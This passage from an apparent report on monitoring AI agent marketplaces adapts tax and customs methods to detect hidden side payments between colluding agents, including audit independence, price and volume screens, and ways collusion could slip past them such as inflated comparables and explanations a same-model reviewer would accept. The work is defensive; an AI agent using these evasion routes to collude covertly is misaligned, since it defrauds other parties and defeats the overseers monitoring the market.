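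Records are also hard to link across companies. Aashis Luitel's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (Stuff, 2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider may each have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the user's instruction. Luitel suggests attaching a task reference number to every request and having each company involved record it. A monitor could use such a number to check whether B's computing time went to the project that B named.

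The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users under documented authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies, according to Stuff. To address part of this problem, EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

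### Who checks the ledger, and from which records

An auditor who depends on A or B may overlook a problem even in a complete ledger. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three kinds of independence, based on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor shares technology with the agent it examines, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside audit that relied on B's own account of its trades would therefore score 0, even if the auditor were entirely free from B's influence.

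Control is strongest when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. A marketplace that earns a commission on A's sales would not meet this standard, because it has a financial reason not to question A's invoices.

The provider's logs are better evidence than B's account because B cannot change them, though the provider still could. In a stronger arrangement, an outside witness holds proof of what the log contained at a given time, which exposes later changes. The highest grade of evidence requires secure hardware that can attest to how a record was produced, to protect against fabricated records. In the example of the missing 400 hours, the monitor needed the provider's original records because an export prepared by B might have left the transfer out.

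Shared technology matters because similar AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss a share p of the problems, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of disguised payments, both miss the same 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is at most as effective as two independent reviewers.

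Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is illustrative, because they assumed the values for shared failures and for the team's willingness to report. They also model shared failures as accidents. An agent trying to hide a payment might weaken the audit further, since it could choose an explanation that a similar model would accept.

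Even an unaltered record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification service that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped reading exactly at the software's size limit. The service could still have put a valid signature on each partial copy. Similarly, an export that stopped after 10,000 transactions could pass every test for tampering and still omit B's gift.

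They recommend that every important record come with a statement of whether collection finished, what it was meant to cover, and what was left out and why. For computing time, the statement would list the accounts and dates covered. If B also had an account with another provider, the monitor could tell from the statement that the ledger did not include it.

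## Setting a fair price with the methods of tax authorities

Tax authorities have long had to estimate fair prices, because companies with the same owner can move profit between countries by choosing the prices they charge each other. Suppose a manufacturer charges its subsidiary $60 for a machine worth $100, and profits are taxed at 25% in the manufacturer's country and 5% in the subsidiary's. The low price moves $40 of profit to the subsidiary and saves the group $8 in tax. B's purchase of computing time also moves value through the price, except that B pays too much instead of too little.

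The usual remedy is the arm's-length principle, under which a tax authority treats related companies as if they had charged each other the arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. The OECD (2022), an association of mostly wealthy countries, describes the principle as the international consensus on valuing cross-border transactions between related companies. Because identical transactions between unrelated parties are rare, examiners applying the US regulation (eCFR, *§ 1.482-1 Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers*) generally look for similar ones, called comparables.

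### Five ways to estimate the price

The OECD's guidelines recognize five methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | Prices of the same or very similar goods in sales between unrelated parties | A price | No close match exists, or the matches differ in ways that nobody can price |
| Resale price | The buyer's resale price and the gross margin of independent resellers | Resale price × (1 − margin) | The buyer uses the good itself or changes it a lot before reselling it |
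| Cost plus | The seller's cost and the markup of independent suppliers | Cost × (1 + markup) | The cost figure is unreliable or has little to do with market value |
| Transactional net margin | One party's net profit relative to its sales, costs or assets, and the same ratio for independent companies | A normal range of profit | The transaction is small, or something else drives profit, such as good management |
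| Profit split | Both parties' combined profit and what each contributed to it | A share of the profit for each | Nobody can compare the contributions, or one party's accounts are missing |

The US regulation does not rank the methods but requires the one that gives the most reliable result in the circumstances. When closely comparable transactions exist, the most reliable method is generally a direct comparison of prices.

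The two profit methods are less useful for detecting a side payment. If A's computing business earns $100,000 on annual sales of $1 million, B's extra $3,000 raises the business's profit margin from 10% to about 10.3%, which is too small a change to notice.

A profit split has a different weakness, because the profit being divided may include the proceeds of collusion. Coca-Cola and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, agreed on a profit split in 1996 for the foreign plants that make the company's drink concentrate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*, the plants would earn 10% of their sales to independent bottlers and half of any remaining profit. On sales of $100 and a profit of $40, a plant would keep $10 plus half of the other $30, or $25 in all. A monitor who divided A's and B's combined profit this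 way would first have to remove the $10,000 that B gained from A's absence, or A's share of that money would be counted as fair.

### Pricing A's computing time

The monitor would start by comparing the price of A's GPU-hours with prices in other sales. Suppose it finds eight sales between unrelated parties in the same month, for the same processor and in similar quantities. The terms still differ, so the monitor adjusts each price to match the terms of B's purchase. One customer paid a year in advance at $1.90 an hour, which at 5% interest is equivalent to about $2.00 on delivery. Another paid $2.30 for hours with guaranteed availability, for which the seller normally charges 30 cents extra, so that price also becomes $2.00.

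Prices can also need adjusting for quantity. In an example from the US regulation, a manufacturer charges unrelated customers $100 a unit, with a 2% discount on orders of 20 and 5% on orders of 100. An order of 60 is halfway between those sizes, so a 3.5% discount is a reasonable estimate. For an order of 1,000, an examiner can't just extrapolate from these discounts and needs a proper analysis. The same difficulty would arise if B bought far more computing time than any independent customer does.

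After the adjustments, the eight prices are $1.70, $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.00, $2.10, $2.30 and $2.60. If the monitor were confident that it had found and corrected every important difference, US rules would accept the full span as the arm's-length range. Usually some differences remain, and examiners then ordinarily use the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The 25th percentile is the lowest price with at least a quarter of the prices at or below it. If the share is exactly a quarter, as it is here, the examiner averages that price with the next one up. This puts the bottom of the range at $1.85. The same procedure puts the top at $2.20, so the estimates of the hidden transfer are:

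low estimate = ($5 − $2.20) × 1,000 = $2,800

high estimate = ($5 − $1.85) × 1,000 = $3,150

A US examiner would ordinarily reset the price to the median, $2, which gives $3,000. But the OECD guidelines accept that any point in the range may be defensible if the comparables are all highly and about equally reliable (the passage appears in TPguidelines' *§ 1.482-1(e)(2) Determination of arm’s length range*). So the monitor should report the whole range of estimates.

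The interquartile range is a poor threshold for flagging prices, however, because about a quarter of the comparables lie above it by definition. A monitor who flagged every price above the range would flag roughly a quarter of honest purchases. B's price stands out because it is almost twice the highest comparable.

The cost-plus method checks the price without relying on those eight sales. If an hour costs A $1.60 and independent suppliers add 15% to 35%, the price should be between $1.84 and $2.16, close to the first estimate. B's $5 represents a markup of more than 200%. The method's weakness is that the cost figure depends on which expenses are counted. If the processor would otherwise sit idle, the added cost of an hour is slightly more than the price of the electricity. The figure is much higher if it includes a share of the spending on hardware, building and staff. A's principal chooses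 how to divide those shared costs, so the monitor needs the underlying invoices.

A cost method can also expose overpricing that a price comparison misses. Purchases at the lysine cartel's fixed price would have looked fair in a price comparison, but that price was 66% to 78% above ADM's reported production cost. A monitor could have compared that markup with the markups of similar manufacturers outside the cartel.

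### Reasons and prices settled in advance

Many countries require large companies to keep files explaining how they set prices with related companies. In the United States, a company that used a reasonable method can avoid some penalties if it had the file ready when it submitted its tax return and hands it over within 30 days of a request.

The timing of a record also affects how examiners treat it. Under the US regulation, they generally accept terms that the parties put in writing before the transaction, as long as the parties then acted accordingly. But they disregard an agreement about who bears a risk if the parties made it after they knew the outcome. A company that charges unusually low prices to win market share must show that independent companies have done the same in similar conditions, and that it settled the plan, its costs and its expected returns beforehand.

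A similar rule for agents could require B, before it pays, to save its stated purpose and the quotes it compared. Software can do this easily. The quotes would be more useful than the stated purpose because the monitor can confirm them with the other sellers, whereas a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any purchase.

In an advance pricing agreement, a company and one or more tax authorities agree on the pricing method for certain transactions before they take place. The agreement lasts for a set number of years and depends on stated assumptions about the business. A marketplace could offer similar agreements to agents that often trade with each other. It might let A and B exchange computing time within 10% of the previous day's average price, and examine only the trades outside that band. This would spare honest partners repeated inquiries. The band should follow the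 market, because a fixed price of $2 would become an overpayment if the market price fell to $1.

Coca-Cola's settlement shows why such an agreement needs a clear end date. It resolved a dispute over tax years 1987 to 1995, but the IRS later abandoned the formula and recalculated the company's tax for 2007 to 2009. Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up* reports that in 2020 the US Tax Court upheld the reallocation of about $9 billion in income from foreign affiliates, which left Coca-Cola owing roughly $2.7 billion in tax. An appeals court heard the company's challenge in June 2026. Agents that had relied on an old pricing rule could make the same complaint if a marketplace changed it without notice.

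### Evidence from export records

Large sets of trade records show that companies charge different prices when they sell to related companies. Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006), in *Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms*, used customs documents for US exports between 1993 and 2000, which state whether each buyer was related to the exporter. They compared each price for a related buyer with the average price that the same firm charged unrelated buyers for the same product, shipped in the same month to the same country by the same mode of transport. About 4 million of more than 15 million sales to related buyers had a matching sale to an unrelated buyer.

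Unrelated buyers paid about 54% more on average than related ones. The paper gives the gap as 43 percent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms. Converted the same way, the gap was about 9% for commodities and 95% for differentiated goods, such as machinery, where products vary more and a fair price is harder to establish.

The estimated price gap depended heavily on the quality of the comparables. When Bernard and colleagues compared prices across firms instead of within the same firm, unrelated buyers appeared to pay about three times as much as related ones. When they also ignored the mode of transport, the ratio rose to nearly seven. Most of that increase presumably came from comparing different goods and sellers. A monitor who used loose comparables for A's GPU-hours could mistake an honest trade for a large hidden transfer.

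Even the closest matches left out packaging, marketing and other services, and sales within a firm may resemble long-term contracts with lower prices. The researchers therefore warn that a gap alone does not imply wrongdoing. Their better evidence of profit shifting is that the gap widened by 0.56 to 0.66 percent for each percentage point by which the destination's tax rate was lower. They estimate that such pricing reduced US corporate tax revenue by $5.5 billion in 2004.

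They also cite an example of overpayment, which is closer to B's case. In 1973, the economist Sanjaya Lall reported that a small sample of Colombian drug companies had paid foreign affiliates 33 to 300 percent more than arm's-length prices. Currency controls at the time gave the companies a reason to move profits abroad by overpaying for imports.

Davies, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door*, used French export data to test whether the prices firms charged their own affiliates fell, relative to prices for outside customers, in countries where the firm could save more tax. They compared each firm's prices for each product across destinations and allowed for distance, tariffs and local incomes, which can affect internal and outside prices differently. They found no evidence of tax avoidance when they left out tax havens.

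The working-paper version, by Davies, Martin and colleagues (2014), covers 735,064 prices from 67,312 firms in 1999. On exports to ten tax havens, firms charged their own affiliates about 11% less than arm's-length prices. The researchers estimate the resulting tax loss at about 1% of French corporate tax revenue. Over 90% of the internal exports to those havens came from 450 firms.

A monitor could copy this design by comparing what B pays A around the tenders that A skips with what it pays at other times. A buyer that is simply bad at bargaining would overpay in both periods. The French and US studies, however, measure averages over huge numbers of sales. They show that mispricing leaves a measurable pattern, but neither could prove that a particular invoice was improper.

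### When a high price pays for something else

A large gap can also arise because the buyer received more than the invoice lists. From 1990 to 1993, Glaxo Canada bought ranitidine, the active ingredient in the ulcer drug Zantac, from a Swiss company in the same group. It paid $1,512 to $1,651 a kilogram, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court sides with GlaxoSmithKline in tax battle with Ottawa* (2012). The Canadian tax authority argued that a reasonable price was what generic drug makers paid, and the trial judge allowed Glaxo Canada only the highest of those prices.

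The judge had disregarded a license agreement under which Glaxo Canada owed the group a 6% royalty on sales, International Tax Review reported. The license gave the company access to other patented drugs and to the know-how needed to make medicines, get them approved and sell them. In 2012, Canada's Supreme Court ruled 7–0 that the license mattered. Justice Marshall Rothstein wrote that Glaxo Canada appeared to be paying for some of these rights through the ranitidine price, according to CHEManager's *Canada's Top Court Rules for Glaxo in Tax Case*. Generic companies had bought only the ingredient, so their prices were not a fair comparison without an adjustment.

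After that ruling, the case went back to the Tax Court. The law firm Fasken (2012) noted that Glaxo Canada still had to prove there that it had paid no more than a reasonable amount.

B could likewise say that the $5 it paid included priority access to A's processors. The monitor should then find out whether B had that right in writing before the sale, whether B used it and what other customers pay for it. Even if the explanation is true, it may account for only part of the gap. If priority access is worth 50 cents an hour, for example, the hidden transfer falls from $3,000 to $2,500.

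Sometimes a second transaction fully offsets the gap. In another example from the US regulation, a parent company bills its subsidiary $125,000 for construction services worth $100,000, but lends it, for free, a machine that would normally rent for $25,000. The errors cancel out, so the examiner makes no adjustment if the parent proves both values and claims the offset before the deadline. A monitor who checked one invoice at a time would flag the construction bill as an overpayment.

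### How far expert valuations can differ

Valuations become far less certain when the parties trade something with no close comparable. Under a September 2010 agreement, Facebook gave its Irish subsidiary rights to use its platform technology outside the United States and Canada. Facebook valued the subsidiary's payment for the technology and related rights at $6.3 billion, while the IRS valued it at $19.9 billion.

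The dispute led to the U.S. Tax Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the court accepted the IRS's method but rejected key figures the agency had used. That brought the two sides' valuations much closer together. Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025) reported that, three months after the decision, Facebook calculated $7.79 billion and the IRS $8.24 billion, and both asked the court to step in again.

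Two competent experts using the same method can therefore differ by billions of dollars because they make different assumptions about the future. A monitor could have the same difficulty valuing B's gift if the dataset was unusual.

### Where tax enforcement is a poor guide

A tax examiner usually knows which companies have the same owner and can concentrate on sales between them. A and B have different owners, so a company register would not lead a monitor to their trades. But US tax law defines control broadly enough to include parties acting together for a common purpose, and it presumes control when someone has shifted income arbitrarily. A monitor would need to be careful with that presumption, because differences in bargaining skill produced large price gaps in Anthropic's marketplace between agents that had no arrangement.

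Tax examiners also don't have to prove intent, because the US regulation lets them correct a price whether it is wrong by accident or by design. But to accuse A and B of a side payment, a monitor needs evidence connecting the $3,000 to the tender, which a benchmark price can't provide.

A marketplace could avoid accusing anyone by adopting the tax authorities' remedy. Its rules might reset any extreme price to the median and refund the difference to the buyer. That would undo B's payment without proof of a favor. But it would also override honest deals, including those where a buyer knowingly paid extra for speed, so it would suit standard goods better than goods that vary in condition, such as second-hand bicycles.

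The most serious difficulty is that inflated sales could themselves be used as comparables. Tax law treats prices between unrelated parties as evidence of the market price, and A and B are formally unrelated, so their $5 sale could enter the benchmark. Adding two such sales to the eight comparables would raise the top of the interquartile range from $2.20 to $2.60. Adding three would raise it to $5, and B's purchase would then pass. The test still works with a few inflated sales, but it fails once they make up more than a quarter of the sample.

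The US regulation ordinarily excludes sales made largely to create a benchmark. In its example, a maker of farm machinery sells 95% of its stock to its own subsidiary, then increases production and sells the extra machines to an outside distributor, partly to establish a market price. An examiner can't use that sale as a comparable. The regulation also excludes a bankrupt competitor's liquidation sale because it falls outside the ordinary course of business. A monitor should similarly exclude A's and B's other trades with each other, and find out who is behind any third party that pays an unusual price.

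Agents that run on the same AI model create a problem that ownership records would not reveal. Their pricing errors may coincide, as those of similar auditors do, so their trades provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If *n* prices vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent prices. Eight prices with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. The interquartile range could look reassuringly narrow simply because eight copies of one model had made the same error. The monitor would do better with a few prices from people, published price lists and agents that run on other models.

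## Screening trade prices and volumes for hidden transfers

A monitor that can estimate a fair price for one trade can repeat the calculation for every trade in the ledger, then look for pairs of agents between which value keeps flowing. A screen is a statistical rule for choosing which trades or pairs to examine more closely. A price screen has five steps:

1. Group comparable trades, such as all sales of hours on the same processor in the same week.
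2. Estimate a benchmark price for each group, either a single figure such as the median or a range.
3. Subtract the benchmark from the price of each trade and multiply by the quantity.
4. Add up the results for each pair of agents, with a plus sign for value moving one way and a minus sign for value moving the other way.
5. Flag the pairs with the largest totals.

The signs in step 4 depend on who is selling. According to HMRC's *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering*, part of a handbook from the UK's tax and customs authority, a price above fair value (over-invoicing) passes value to the seller, while a price below it (under-invoicing) passes value to the buyer, who can resell the goods at fair value. B can therefore reward A by overpaying as a buyer or undercharging as a seller, and the monitor has to count both.

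Suppose the monitor finds ten comparable sales of GPU-hours in the week of B's purchase, at $1.70, $1.80, $1.90, $1.90, $2.00, $2.00, $2.10, $2.20, $2.30 and $2.60. The median is $2 and the interquartile range runs from $1.90 to $2.20. A and B traded with each other four times that week:

| Trade | Price per hour | Value passed to A, measured from the median | Value passed to A, measured from the range |
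|---|---|---|---|
| B buys 1,000 hours from A | $5.00 | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| B buys 500 hours from A | $2.10 | $50 | $0 |
| A buys 300 hours from B | $1.50 | $150 | $120 |
| A buys 200 hours from B | $2.40 | −$80 | −$40 |
| Total | | $3,120 | $2,880 |

The last column uses the formulas that Nastav (2021), in *Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows*, taught to government statisticians at a United Nations workshop:

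overvalued amount = quantity × max(0, price − upper limit)

undervalued amount = quantity × max(0, lower limit − price)

These formulas ignore any price inside the range, so they give a lower total. The monitor should also keep a separate total for each direction, because side payments in opposite directions would cancel out in a net total.

The more an inquiry costs, the larger the total must be before the monitor acts. De Boyrie, Pak and Zdanowicz, in *Money laundering and income tax evasion*, suggest weighing costs and benefits to decide how many audits and cargo inspections to carry out. If an inquiry costs $200 and one flagged pair in ten has made a side payment, an inquiry pays for itself only when the total exceeds $2,000, and the total for A and B is well above that.

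### Three versions of the screen

The simplest version is a fixed price filter, which flags any price more than a set distance from a central price. With a limit of 50% either side of $2, the monitor would flag prices above $3 or below $1. Nastav recommends asking experts on each product to set the distance, taking account of price swings, contract terms and transport costs. A fixed filter is easy to run and explain, but it applies the same limits to an urgent order for guaranteed hours as to any other order.

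A regression can allow for such differences. It uses past sales to estimate how much each feature of a trade raises or lowers the price. Suppose it shows that an order of 1,000 hours normally gets 5% off, guaranteed availability adds 15%, and a busy week adds 10%. If all three apply to B's purchase, then

expected price = $2 × 0.95 × 1.15 × 1.10 = $2.40

and the hidden transfer falls to $2,600. The monitor needs far more than ten sales to estimate these effects reliably. It should leave A's and B's trades with each other out of the estimation, and it should get the features from the cloud provider. If A could simply label its hours "guaranteed", the label would explain away part of the overpayment.

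The third version tests whether one counterparty persistently gets better terms than others. The monitor calculates what A usually charges other buyers per hour and what B usually pays other sellers. If both figures are 5 cents above the median, A and B should trade at about $2.10, so B has overpaid by $2,900. This comparison helps distinguish hidden transfers from the unequal bargaining that Anthropic found in its office marketplace. A weak negotiator overpays many sellers, so overpaying only A needs some other explanation.

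This test can also reveal small overpayments that a price filter misses. Suppose B buys 2,000 hours from A every month for a year, always at $2.20 when the expected price is $2.10. Every purchase falls inside the interquartile range, so the filter flags none of them. But over the year B overpays A by $2,400, more than the $2,000 A needs to make up for missing the tender.

If honest prices land above and below the expected price equally often, the chance that all twelve land above it is 1 in 4,096. This isn't conclusive in a marketplace with 10,000 such pairs, because two or three would show the same pattern by luck. The calculation also assumes twelve separate decisions. If the agents fixed the price once, in a year-long contract, the monitor has only one decision to judge.

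### Purchases that exceed any plausible need

Price screens can't detect a payment made by buying too much at a fair price. For this the monitor needs a volume screen, which compares what an agent bought with what it could plausibly use:

excess = purchases − (expected use + normal reserve − stock on hand)

Suppose B uses 2,600 GPU-hours a month, likes to keep 1,300 in reserve and has 1,500 on hand, so it needs to buy 2,400. If it buys 4,100 from A at $2 an hour, it buys 1,700 more than it needs, but the price screen shows no hidden transfer. If A's processors would otherwise have been idle and cost 20 cents an hour to run, A earns $1.80 on each extra hour, or $3,060 in all. The lysine and citric acid cartels compensated their members through unneeded purchases like these.

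B may have a good reason to stockpile, such as an expected price rise or a large project starting next month. The monitor can wait to see whether B uses the hours, resells them or lets them expire. It can also check where B bought them, since a buyer preparing for a shortage has little reason to buy everything from one seller unless that seller is cheaper or more reliable.

The extreme case is a purchase of goods that do not exist. HMRC calls this fictitious trading, or phantom shipping, and the conspirators may prepare a full set of shipping and customs papers. HMRC's *Customs data to identify trade-based money laundering* describes an investigation of eight companies whose paperwork showed goods moving. Officials found that none of the eight had applied for the registration number that every company needs to move goods into or out of the UK, and none had made an import declaration. The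 paperwork was internally consistent, but the investigators disproved it with records that the suspects did not control. A cloud provider's meter can similarly be used to check whether computing time that one agent claims to have sold to another was actually used.

### What customs records reveal

Customs agencies have used price screens longer than anyone else, and governments still treat false invoices as a serious problem. HMRC published a handbook on trade-based money laundering in October 2025 (A&O Shearman, *HMRC releases handbook to tackle trade-based money laundering*, 2025), and US customs officials had updated their list of warning signs that July (Diaz Trade Law, *Trade-Based Money Laundering Red Flags*). The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* is the most relevant to side payments because it covers bribes that companies pay to officials for contracts.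 It lists over-invoicing for goods or services, sham invoices, shell companies and offshore accounts as methods that frequently conceal those bribes.

HMRC also points out that most customs agencies concentrate on imports, because import duties depend on the declared value, so criminals can overvalue exports with less risk. A marketplace that investigated only buyers' complaints would similarly miss buyers that overpaid on purpose, since they would not complain.

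In the best-known price-filter study, *U.S. Trade with the World* (2002), Pak and Zdanowicz used US trade records for 2001 to calculate price quartiles for each product and partner country. They then added up the amounts by which import prices exceeded the upper quartile and export prices fell below the lower one, since both kinds of mispricing move income out of the United States. The total was $156.2 billion, or $53.1 billion in lost tax at an assumed rate of 34%.

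The prices Pak and Zdanowicz found include $973 each for plastic buckets from the Czech Republic, $4,122 a kilogram for tissue paper from China, and $52 each for missile and rocket launchers exported to Israel. A side payment could produce prices like these, but so could a misplaced decimal point or a box recorded as a single item. They assumed that the government's quality controls kept such errors to a minimum.

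In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products. If importers had declared everything honestly and officials had made no errors, the two figures for each product would have matched.

On average, China recorded more than Hong Kong did, apparently because its customs officers counted some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong. A monitor checking only the average gap would therefore have seen no sign of evasion. Fisman and Wei found that the ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's rose by about 3% for each additional percentage point of Chinese tax on a product. The miscounted goods don't explain that pattern, because the tax on a product was the same whichever route it took.

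They also found strong evidence that importers labeled highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. In 1996, for example, tax rates on closely related furniture products differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and the difference in the evasion gap shrank to about 3%.

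This is stronger evidence than a list of odd prices because it connects the discrepancy to a motive. But the method depends on the two sides giving different accounts. Hong Kong exporters had little reason to repeat a lie told to Chinese customs, whereas A and B would both record $5. The monitor can still test for motive by comparing prices around tenders with prices at other times, as described earlier. It can also check whether a pair's goods belong in the category that makes their price look normal.

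### Are the gaps illicit or just unexplained?

Critics of these studies object mainly that product categories are too broad, so honest differences in quality look like fraud. In a recent example, the average declared value of one type of gas range imported into the United States from Thailand fell from $374 between January and May 2025 to $190 in June and $175 in July, according to American Action Forum's *Tariff Fraud or Data Flawed*. Importers may have understated prices to avoid new tariffs, or they may have switched to cheaper models. The data may also be wrong.

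A filter based on quartiles always flags some honest prices, and the amounts can add up. Suppose that each of the ten comparable sales was for 1,000 hours and that none involved a favor. The two highest prices are 10 and 40 cents above the upper quartile, and the two lowest are 10 and 20 cents below the lower quartile. The filter would count $800 of the $20,500 in sales, or 3.9%, as mispricing.

In *Abnormal pricing in international commodity trade*, Mehrotra and Carbonnier (2021) applied the quartile method to Swiss imports of coffee and cocoa beans between 2011 and 2017. They classed 3% of the coffee and 5% of the cocoa, by value, as undervalued. Ordinary variation could produce shares that large, and Swiss customs records don't state the variety or quality of the beans. The researchers accept that the method labels some trades abnormal by definition, so they use the results mainly to show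 auditors which countries' exports are consistently underpriced.

Pak and Zdanowicz's results by country also suggest that they counted a lot of honest trade. Japan, Canada and Germany together account for 41% of the income that supposedly left the United States. None is a tax haven, but all three trade heavily with the United States in goods that vary widely in quality.

Nitsch (2017) makes the broadest criticism in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, arguing that the limits of a price filter are arbitrary, so researchers can change the estimate by moving them. Price filters also ignore false quantities. Studies that compare two countries' records also have problems, and their results differ widely. For 2010, one estimate of the money leaving Africa through false invoices was $40 billion, and another was $55 billion for sub-Saharan Africa alone. Nitsch concludes that such estimates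 are largely a matter of faith.

Defenders reply that the estimates are, if anything, too low. Pak and Zdanowicz left out goods without recorded quantities, and measured each gap from the edge of the range instead of the median. Global Financial Integrity's *Trade Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere 2013–2022* (2026), which compares countries' trade records, accepts that some gaps have harmless causes but argues that large gaps lasting for years strongly indicate false invoicing. It also argues that its totals are probably lower bounds because they exclude services, cash smuggling and anything that leaves no trace in customs data.

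Missing a great deal of fraud doesn't make a study's estimate a lower bound. As Nitsch points out, the study can still overstate the total if it counts enough honest trade as illicit. Looking for discrepancies that persist only partly solves this problem, because harmless causes can persist too. Between 2008 and 2011, Zambia recorded more than half of its exports as going to Switzerland, while Swiss records of imports from Zambia were about 6,000 times smaller. The companies that bought Zambia's copper had their headquarters in Switzerland, but the metal did not go there. Similarly, an agent that always buys a better grade of computing time would always appear to overpay.

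A more modest but convincing defense of price screens is that they help auditors choose which transactions to investigate. *Measuring abnormal pricing*, a study of US banana imports, describes the usual methods as a first approximation that needs further investigation. *Detecting Abnormal Pricing in International Trade* uses a filter to reduce millions of transactions between Greece and the United States to a ranked list for auditors. A ranking can be useful even if the dollar totals are wrong, provided that real side payments tend to appear near the top. A monitor of AI agents should likewise use its screen to rank transactions for review, and should not publish the sum of all hidden transfers as an estimate of corruption.

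### Keeping suspect trades out of the benchmark

As the tax example showed, a few inflated sales can distort a benchmark range. Averages are even easier to distort, especially when they are weighted by trade size.

Suppose the ten comparable sales were for only 100 hours each, and the monitor includes B's purchase of 1,000 hours at $5 among them. The quantity-weighted average price rises from $2.05 to $3.53, which would cut the apparent hidden transfer from $2,950 to about $1,475. The median stays at $2 and would reach $5 only if inflated sales outnumbered the others.

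A monitor can protect an average by removing extreme prices before calculating it. UNCTAD's *Price Filter Method* (2021), a training exercise from the UN's trade and development body, tells students to do this. But the monitor must still test the trades it removed. UNCTAD describes a study of South African imports in which researchers discarded product groups with fewer than five trades, removed extreme prices in two further rounds, and applied the price filter only to the roughly 7 million remaining records. This protected their totals from typing errors, but a monitor that did the same to the GPU market would probably discard B's $5 purchase as an error and never examine it.

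Applying a quartile filter repeatedly can also make honest trades look suspicious. If the monitor drops the four prices outside the range of $1.90 to $2.20 and recalculates, the new range ends at $2.10, which excludes the honest sale at $2.20. Removing only prices far from the median, and doing so once, is safer.

Neither a median nor a cleaned average works as a benchmark when most of the market is suspect. UNCTAD cites a study of Brazilian soybean exports in which researchers estimated underpricing of about $504 million from 2012 to 2020, just under 1% of exports. They built their benchmark from the exporters' own prices, but about 99% of the sales were to affiliated companies in places with favorable tax rules. They warned that the benchmark was therefore probably too low, and that a reliable estimate needed prices from outside those sales.

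Mehrotra and Carbonnier checked Switzerland's gold imports against the daily London prices of gold and silver. They adjusted these prices for the purity of the metal from each country, since the bars that mines produce can contain anything from 2.8% to 95% gold and silver, and allowed 5% either way for refining, transport and other costs. By this measure, Switzerland imported CHF 21.7 billion of undervalued gold between 2011 and 2017, or 4.5% of its gold imports, and only CHF 18.3 million of overvalued gold.

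Random differences in quality should produce errors in both directions, so such a lopsided result needs a different explanation. Sellers may have underpriced the gold, or the benchmark may have assumed too much purity, which would make fair prices look low. The customs records did not state the purity of each shipment. Using outside prices prevents the suspects from distorting the benchmark, but makes the result depend on the monitor's adjustments.

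For computing time, the monitor could take the outside price from the published rates of large cloud providers, adjusted for the processor and the terms of sale. It can also calculate a median price that leaves out agents that both buy from and sell to each other, because they have the most opportunity to trade favors through prices. It would still test their trades against that median. In a small market, leaving them out may reduce the comparable sales to two or three, and then the published rates are the better benchmark.

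## Valuing transfers of compute, data, effort and information

Many transfers have no price, so a price screen cannot assess them. If B gives A 400 GPU-hours without an invoice, or a copy of a dataset that would cost $3,000 to license, even a complete ledger records only what moved and when. To judge whether a gift could have made up for the $2,000 that A lost by staying out of the tender, the monitor has to put a dollar value on the gift.

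The giver's cost and the receiver's benefit can differ greatly. Suppose B has processors that would otherwise sit idle and cost 20 cents an hour to run. Lending A 1,000 hours costs B $200, but it saves A $2,000 if A would have bought the hours at the going price of $2 each. A's gain for each dollar the payment costs B, k, is therefore 10, compared with at most 1 for a disguised cash payment. Measures that make disguised cash payments more wasteful have no effect on this kind of transfer.

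### Four measures of value

The table applies four measures to the 400 prepaid hours that B moved to A's account.

| Measure | Formula | Value of the 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | going price × quantity | $2 × 400 = $800 |
| Replacement cost | receiver's cost of the cheapest adequate substitute | $680, if A could have bought similar hours at $1.70 |
| Opportunity cost | (running cost + shadow price) × quantity | $0 if B's hours were about to expire, $800 if B had to replace them at $2 |
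| Receiver's gain | receiver's profit with the transfer − its profit without it | $680 if A would otherwise have bought the hours, $0 if it never used them |

The shadow price of a resource is the extra profit its owner could earn from one more unit. If the owner has idle processors, the shadow price is zero, so giving away an hour of processor time costs the owner only the 20 cents needed to run it. If the processors are fully booked and the owner turns away a customer who would have paid $2, the shadow price is $1.80 and the hour costs the owner $2. If that customer had an urgent job and would have paid $6, the hour costs $6.

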